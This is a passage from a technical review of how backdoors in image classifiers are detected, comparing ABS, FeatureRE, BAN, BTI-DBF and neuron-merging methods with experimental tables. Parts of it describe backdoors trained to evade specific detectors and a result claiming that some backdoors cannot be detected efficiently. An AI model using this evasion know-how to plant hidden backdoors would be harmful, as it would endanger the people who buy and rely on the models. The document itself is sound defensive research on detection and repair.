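The early detections relied on a shortcut the networks had learned. The sunrise style gives photos a purple tint, and Cheng and colleagues show a model that had learned to respond to the tint, so a plain purple filter activated the backdoor. ABS's 36-weight filter can reproduce a tint like this. The retraining taught the models to ignore such shortcuts and still respond to the full style. It took 1 to 2.5 hours, and hardly affected accuracy or attack success on the six small-image models.

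Cheng and colleagues also examined the neurons in those six models after each round of retraining. They called a neuron compromised if the real trigger raised its activation substantially. A neuron can meet this definition without being able to force the label. In the VGG model for GTSRB, the number of compromised neurons fell over the rounds, especially in the early layers. The team then tried to build a trigger from each remaining compromised neuron separately. The number of neurons that produced a trigger about as effective as the real one fell even faster. The other five models behaved similarly.

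The number of compromised neurons can fall as a backdoor spreads, because the count leaves out neurons that respond only weakly. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 20 and the trigger raises five neurons by 40 each, giving a count of five. If retraining changes the network so that the trigger raises 50 neurons by 4 each, the count drops to zero, although ten times as many neurons now take part. Cheng and colleagues describe much the same change, with more neurons representing the trigger and each one behaving less unusually. They say the reconstructions fail because the remaining compromised neurons work together with others, so raising one at a time no longer recovers the feature.

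Retraining had made the models ignore the simple colour changes that ABS's filter search can produce, which might be a simpler reason why ABS missed them. The limits of this search could also explain the four misses before retraining, if those networks had learned something that a shared colour matrix can't imitate.

The neuron-by-neuron test avoids part of this problem because Cheng and colleagues replaced the 36 weights with a small image-to-image network, which can make far more complicated changes. They also used the real trigger to choose the neurons, so a poor ranking can't have caused the failures. Coupling between neurons is therefore a plausible explanation.

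It's still not proof. The image-to-image network was slightly simpler than the one that produced the real trigger, so it may have been unable to copy the style whichever neurons it targeted. The retraining also continues until this kind of search stops working or the attacker runs out of computing time, so the final failures are partly a result of the design. The team tried only one neuron at a time in this test, so the results don't show that a search using the whole group would have succeeded.

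### Backdoors hidden behind a hard computation

Some backdoors may be hard for any efficient scanner to detect. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove that for one kind of backdoor, telling the trojaned model from a slightly noisy copy of the clean model is as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, conjecture something similar for backdoors that amplify directions a network has already learned.

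Neither team tested ABS. Choudhary and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. The shares of trojaned models and noisy clean models that each scanner flagged differed by an average of 12 percentage points. Eggen and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, SmoothInv and several backdoor removal methods.

If its assumptions hold, the proof covers every efficient scanner, including ABS. But the guarantee applies as layers grow, so it doesn't give a firm limit for a network of a particular size. Eggen and colleagues also object that ordinary training wouldn't produce a model like the noisy copy, which makes it a questionable standard for "clean".

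### Missing the neuron and missing the trigger

As in the constructed networks, a trained backdoor can escape at either step of the scan. Stimulation misses it when no single neuron in the scanned layers can raise the target label's score much. A backdoor that isn't fully distributed can also escape if ten benign neurons have stronger effects than its own neurons and keep them off the candidate list. Checking more candidates helps when the backdoor's neurons rank too low, but not when every neuron's stimulation curve is flat.

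Reconstruction fails when a backdoor neuron is on the list but the search activates it without the other neurons it depends on. A better search, such as the one in the competition version, might still succeed in that case, but no search will help if stimulation never identifies a backdoor neuron or the right label.

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can find out which failure occurred, because they have the real trigger. They can record each neuron's activation on triggered images, then set one neuron at a time to that value on clean images. If no neuron forces the label, even at higher values, the backdoor is distributed. If one does but ABS did not rank it in the top ten, stimulation missed it. If ABS did rank it there, the problem is in the reconstruction, and the researchers can compare the loss for the real trigger with the loss for the patch that ABS found. If the real trigger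 has a lower loss, the search stopped at a worse solution, and if it has a higher loss, the loss function is the problem because it scores the wrong patch as better.

None of the studies that ran ABS reports all of these checks. Qiu and colleagues give REASR scores, and Veldanda and Garg give only the verdict. Cheng and colleagues come closest. They started from neurons that they knew responded to the trigger and showed that the trigger could no longer be recovered from most of them, but they didn't test whether stimulating any of those neurons could still force the label.

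## Methods that act on many neurons at once

A defender can't stimulate every possible group of neurons, so several later detectors use a rule to decide which neurons to change together. Each replaces the one-neuron assumption with another assumption about how the network stores the backdoor. Each should therefore find some distributed backdoors and miss others.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

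Network abstraction replaces a network with a smaller one that behaves in nearly the same way. Ashok et al. (2020) built DeepAbstract to do this because proving that a large network is robust takes a lot of computation. DeepAbstract groups neurons by how they behave rather than by how similar their weights are.

Dhonthi and colleagues used DeepAbstract for the merging version of their grouping method, described earlier. DeepAbstract keeps one representative neuron from each group and adds the outgoing weights of the others to its weights. If neurons a and b always have about the same activation, r, then a neuron in the next layer that receives w_a · a + w_b · b receives about (w_a + w_b) · r, so replacing both neurons with one changes that input little.

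Stimulating r in the merged network has the same effect as setting a and b to the same value in the original. The scan can therefore test a whole group with the same amount of computation as a single neuron. In the capped network described earlier, the target label's logit is Z = 3 · relu(cap(a) + cap(b) − 6), and raising either neuron alone leaves the logit at 0. Both neurons are at 0 on clean images, so they would probably be grouped together. The merged network computes 3 · relu(2 · cap(r) − 6), and raising r to 7 gives 12, the same logit as the real trigger.

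This works only if the groups fit the way the backdoor uses its neurons. If clean images usually activated b but not a, the two would end up in different groups. If the trigger had to raise a and lower b, setting both to the same value would miss the backdoor even if they shared a group. A group of quiet neurons may also include benign ones whose effects mask the backdoor's.

Dhonthi and colleagues merged neurons only in fully connected networks, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. For convolutional networks, they stimulated only each group's representative in the original network, which loses the advantage of stimulating the whole group together. They tested both versions on traffic sign models with a small red patch as the trigger.

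| Network | Neurons that yielded a working trigger (grouping / ABS) | Time to form groups | Stimulation time (grouping / ABS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 10 / 7 | 27 s | 120 s / 301 s |
| Fully connected, 4 hidden layers | 8 / 6 | 42 s | 131 s / 175 s |
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 5 / 4 | 63 s | 121 s / 211 s |
| Small convolutional network | 2 / 2 | 1,684 s | 156 s / 174 s |
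| LeNet | 12 / 12 | 99 s | 133 s / 134 s |
| AlexNet | 5 / 2 | 446 s | 234 s / 236 s |
| VGG | 2 / 1 | 681 s | 330 s / 342 s |

Merging saved time on two of the three fully connected networks and made no net difference on the third. On the convolutional networks, forming the groups took far more time than it saved. The method in the Utrecht thesis, *Improving neural network trojan detection via network abstraction*, likewise made stimulation faster for only one model. Across six triggers of varying visibility, it found up to 59% more trojaned neurons and raised the REASR by up to 33%.

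A method can find more trojaned neurons without detecting more trojaned models. Each network in the table had one planted backdoor, and in every network ABS found at least one neuron that led to a working trigger. A better test is how often one method finds a working trigger when the other finds none. Dhonthi and colleagues also tried fainter, blue and elongated triggers, in 35 combinations of network and trigger. Grouping found a working trigger in six cases where ABS found none, and the reverse happened once. Five of those six cases involved convolutional networks, so merging can't explain them. The comparison included no benign models, so some of the extra triggers may be natural ones.

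### A group of features with fixed values

In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, introduced FeatureRE. It assumes that a trigger sets certain features to nearly the same values on every image, while the other features vary with the picture. If a is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer, triggered images should lie close to the set

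H = {a : m ∘ a = m ∘ t},

where the mask m selects some of the activations and t gives their values. The paper calls H a hyperplane. The ridge at α ≈ 70 in the explanation of ABS is the special case in which the mask selects one neuron. By default, FeatureRE lets the mask cover 5% of the layer, which is about 410 of the 8,192 activations in a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10.

To check the premise, Wang and colleagues trojaned ResNet18 models with six attacks. They used the real triggers to find the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor, then plotted the Euclidean length of those neurons' activations. Most triggered images had similar lengths, and clean images did not. This only partly supports the premise, because different activations can have the same length, as (3, 4) and (5, 0) do.

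The detector splits the model into A, which runs from the image to the last convolutional layer, and B, which runs from there to the logits. An image-to-image network F stands in for the trigger. For each possible target label y, the search adjusts F and m to minimize

L(B((1 − m) ∘ a + m ∘ t), y), where t is the average of m ∘ A(F(x)) over the clean images x.

FeatureRE searches for activations that make the model predict a label y. It takes a clean image's activations, overwrites the selected ones with their average values on altered images, and checks what the rest of the model predicts. The loss is low when that prediction is y. The alterations to the images must be slight, the selected activations must vary little between altered images, and the mask that selects them must stay small. If the overwriting produces label y more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE classifies the model as trojaned.

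This amounts to stimulating a group of neurons with values taken from altered images instead of a sweep. It could expose the capped backdoor, since a mask that selects both a and b gives the target label its full logit of 12. But the check leaves unselected activations at their clean values, and F may change those too, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the altered image itself would get the target label.

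Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE directly with ABS, using ten clean images per class. WaNet is the warping attack, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

| Data set and model | Attack | Trojaned models caught (ABS / FeatureRE) | Clean models flagged (ABS / FeatureRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | WaNet | 7 / 9 of 10 | 2 / 1 of 10 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 variant | WaNet | 5 / 8 of 10 | 0 / 0 of 10 |
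| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | BadNets patch | 18 / 20 of 20 | 0 / 1 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Photo filter | 13 / 18 of 20 | 0 / 1 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | WaNet | 11 / 18 of 20 | 0 / 1 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Input-aware | 3 / 19 of 20 | 0 / 1 of 20 |

The average accuracy is 93% for FeatureRE and 77% for ABS. Shiqing Ma helped develop both methods, so careless use of ABS is a less likely explanation for the gap. But FeatureRE differs from ABS in two ways. It uses a group of features instead of one neuron, and a flexible image-to-image network instead of a patch or a simple filter. The gap is small for patches, which ABS can reproduce, and largest for triggers that change with every image, which it can't. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better trigger reconstruction. Separating the two effects would have required running FeatureRE's search with a mask limited to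 one neuron.

### Noise on every neuron

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that slightly changes all the neurons, rather than a group chosen in advance, in whatever way most reduces the model's accuracy on clean images. Xu, Liu and colleagues expect this noise to spread a benign model's errors across many labels. In a trojaned model, some of the noise should strengthen the shortcut to the target label, so the errors should concentrate on that label.

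With noise, a neuron with inputs h, weights w, bias b and nonlinear function σ outputs

σ((1 + δ) w · h + (1 + ξ) b).

Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, and a limit ε keeps them small. BAN starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts all of them to maximize the classification loss on clean images. The objective doesn't include a target label, so one search covers every label.

In a made-up example, this can expose neurons that work only together. In the capped network, let a = relu(s − 10), where s is a weighted sum that equals 9 on clean images, and let b work the same way. Both neurons output 0 on clean images. With ε = 0.3, the noise can raise a to relu(1.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.7, and do the same to b. Then Z = 3 × (4.7 + 4.7 − 6) = 10.2, just above a rival logit of 10. Changing only a would leave Z at 0. If s were 1 on clean images, the noise could raise the sum only to 1.3 − 7 = −5.7,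 so both neurons would still output 0 and the noise would miss the backdoor.

Noise alone gave results that varied a lot between runs, so BAN also learns a mask m over the features that enter the final layer. It minimizes

L(features ∘ m) − L(features ∘ (1 − m)) + λ · |m|,

where L is the loss for the correct label. The first term makes the selected features good at producing the correct label, and the second makes the remaining features bad at it. The last term keeps the mask small. BAN then runs clean images through the noisy network, passes only the remaining features to the final layer, and counts the predictions. If the errors concentrate on one label, BAN flags the model and treats that label as the target. For backdoors that send each class to a different label, it looks at each class separately.

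The mask comes from an earlier detector, BTI-DBF, which assumes that ordinary classification and the backdoor use separate features. BTI-DBF first finds a mask that separates these features, then trains a network to generate triggers that leave the ordinary features alone and change the others as much as possible. Xu and colleagues found that the first step doesn't penalize the size of the mask, so the search can select nearly every feature as ordinary. Adding the penalty made a large difference on ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10, with 20 models per attack.

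| Attack | Original BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with the penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blend | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| WaNet | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-aware | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| BppAttack | 20 | 20 | 20 |

None of the three flagged any of the 20 clean models. The paper reports that BAN's average detection success is 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's. Its main results, on three architectures with CIFAR-10, show a slightly larger gap of 10.8 percentage points (97.2% against 86.4%). These results compare BAN with the repaired BTI-DBF, and the original would evidently do worse. A defender who already has BTI-DBF could thus get much of the benefit by adding one term to its loss.

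BAN was also faster, taking 56 seconds instead of 77 on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes instead of 97 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. However, it used 1% of the training set, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10, while ABS can work with ten.

### Which distributed backdoors each method should find

All of these methods can in principle find some backdoors that no single neuron can activate.

| Method | What it assumes | A distributed backdoor that fits | One that doesn't |
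|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Neurons that behave alike on clean images work together in the backdoor | Two neurons that are both silent on clean images | A silent neuron paired with a busy one |
| FeatureRE | The trigger sets a small group of features to nearly fixed values | 50 features that take the same values on every triggered image | 2,000 features that each shift slightly |
| BTI-DBF | The backdoor and ordinary classification use separate features | Hundreds of features that only the backdoor uses | Features that the backdoor shares with ordinary classes |
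| BAN | Small changes to the neurons can push clean images towards the target label | Neurons that clean images almost activate | Neurons that clean images leave far below their threshold |

BAN partly shares BTI-DBF's assumption because it uses the same kind of mask. If the backdoor relies on features that the mask marks as ordinary, BAN discards them before it counts the predictions.

Xu and colleagues argue that backdoor features are clearly separate from normal ones in attacks such as WaNet, but only weakly separate in simple patch attacks. When they gave the final layer only the supposed backdoor features, the loss was 2.34 for WaNet but 0.26 for BadNets, a patch attack, so those features in the BadNets model still mostly produced the correct label. This would explain why detectors that look for separate backdoor features can struggle with patches, which are the easiest triggers for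 ABS to reconstruct.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the mask had classed about 90% of the WaNet model's features as ordinary, even with the penalty. A final layer that receives almost no input can do no better than chance, which gives a loss of about 2.3 with ten labels. Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning to dismiss a high loss for BadNets when the penalty is absent.

Yu and colleagues provide further evidence that the architecture matters. In their plots of features from several trojaned CIFAR-10 models, triggered images from the Blend attack formed their own cluster in a ResNet18 but mixed with clean images in a GoogLeNet. BppAttack's triggered images were separate from clean images in one ResNet variant but mixed with them in an EfficientNet. A defender therefore can't tell from the type of trigger alone whether the backdoor's features will be separate from clean ones.

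### Later tests

FeatureRE did much worse in other researchers' experiments. In the BAN comparison, its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.5%, and it caught 14 of 20 BadNets models on ResNet18, down from 20 of 20 in its own paper. On VGG16, it caught only 5 of 20 BppAttack models. In the 2026 benchmark by Yu and colleagues, it caught 44% of trojaned models overall, ranging from 75% on MNIST to 27% on CIFAR-10. It also flagged 14% of the clean CIFAR-10 models, so a flag on a CIFAR-10 model was only weak evidence of a backdoor.

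The missed backdoors may still have had a shared set of feature values that the search failed to find. These failures fit the broader finding by Abad and colleagues that the performance of backdoor defences depends heavily on the architecture and the data set.

Attackers can also train backdoors to violate a defence's assumptions. When FeatureRE's developers trained backdoors to break the fixed-value pattern, its detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. But the evasion also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%, low enough for a careful buyer to notice. Xu and colleagues tested BAN on 20 models backdoored with an attack that works on only some source classes and varies the trigger from image to image. BAN and the repaired BTI-DBF detected all 20, while FeatureRE detected none. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of published defences had been tested against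 an attacker who knew how they worked.

In 2025, Xu and Koffas, two of BAN's developers, and their colleagues ran a harder test, training 60 ResNet18 models with a backdoor designed to leave no prominent neurons. FeatureRE detected none of the models and BTI-DBF detected 11. Even when the team used the real trigger to find the most responsive neurons, pruning them lowered accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the backdoor shared neurons with ordinary classification. Such a backdoor should be hard for both methods to detect, but the trigger also resembled features of the target class, which may have contributed to the low detection rates.

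The team didn't include BAN among the five model detectors in that test, but they did add noise to the neurons. At the highest noise level, accuracy on clean images fell to 82% for a benign model and 84% for a trojaned one, so the trojaned model was no more sensitive to the noise. This result casts doubt on BAN but doesn't show that it would fail, because BAN looks at which classes the model wrongly predicts, and the team reported only how many errors there were. The benchmark by Yu and colleagues doesn't include BAN either, so the evidence for it comes mainly from its developers.

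### What the defender loses without a suspect neuron

When ABS succeeds, the defender gets a neuron, a label and a picture of the trigger, and can check whether the trigger works through that neuron. BAN's detection step gives a label, a mask over thousands of features and a noise value for every neuron. The defender can't add the mask or the noise to a photo, so BAN has no equivalent of the REASR test on held-out images. A buyer who suspects a supplier of sabotage would have a stronger case with a trigger from ABS, such as a yellow rectangle that makes the model classify every picture as an airplane.

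FeatureRE still produces an altered image, but its mask can select hundreds of features. Some may be essential to the backdoor, while others may just change along with it. To find the smallest group that works, the defender would have to test subsets, and there would again be too many combinations to try.

A model can be repaired without identifying individual compromised neurons. After detecting a backdoor, Xu and colleagues retrain the model to give correct labels both with and without the noise. Across five attacks on ResNet18, this cut the average attack success rate from 99.3% to 2.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. FeatureRE's repair reverses the sign of every activation that its mask selects, so it depends on the mask selecting the right group. In its developers' tests, the repair cut the average attack success rate to 0.3% across filter, WaNet and input-aware attacks.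 When Xu and colleagues tested it, it removed the WaNet and input-aware backdoors but left BadNets and BppAttack with success rates above 98%.
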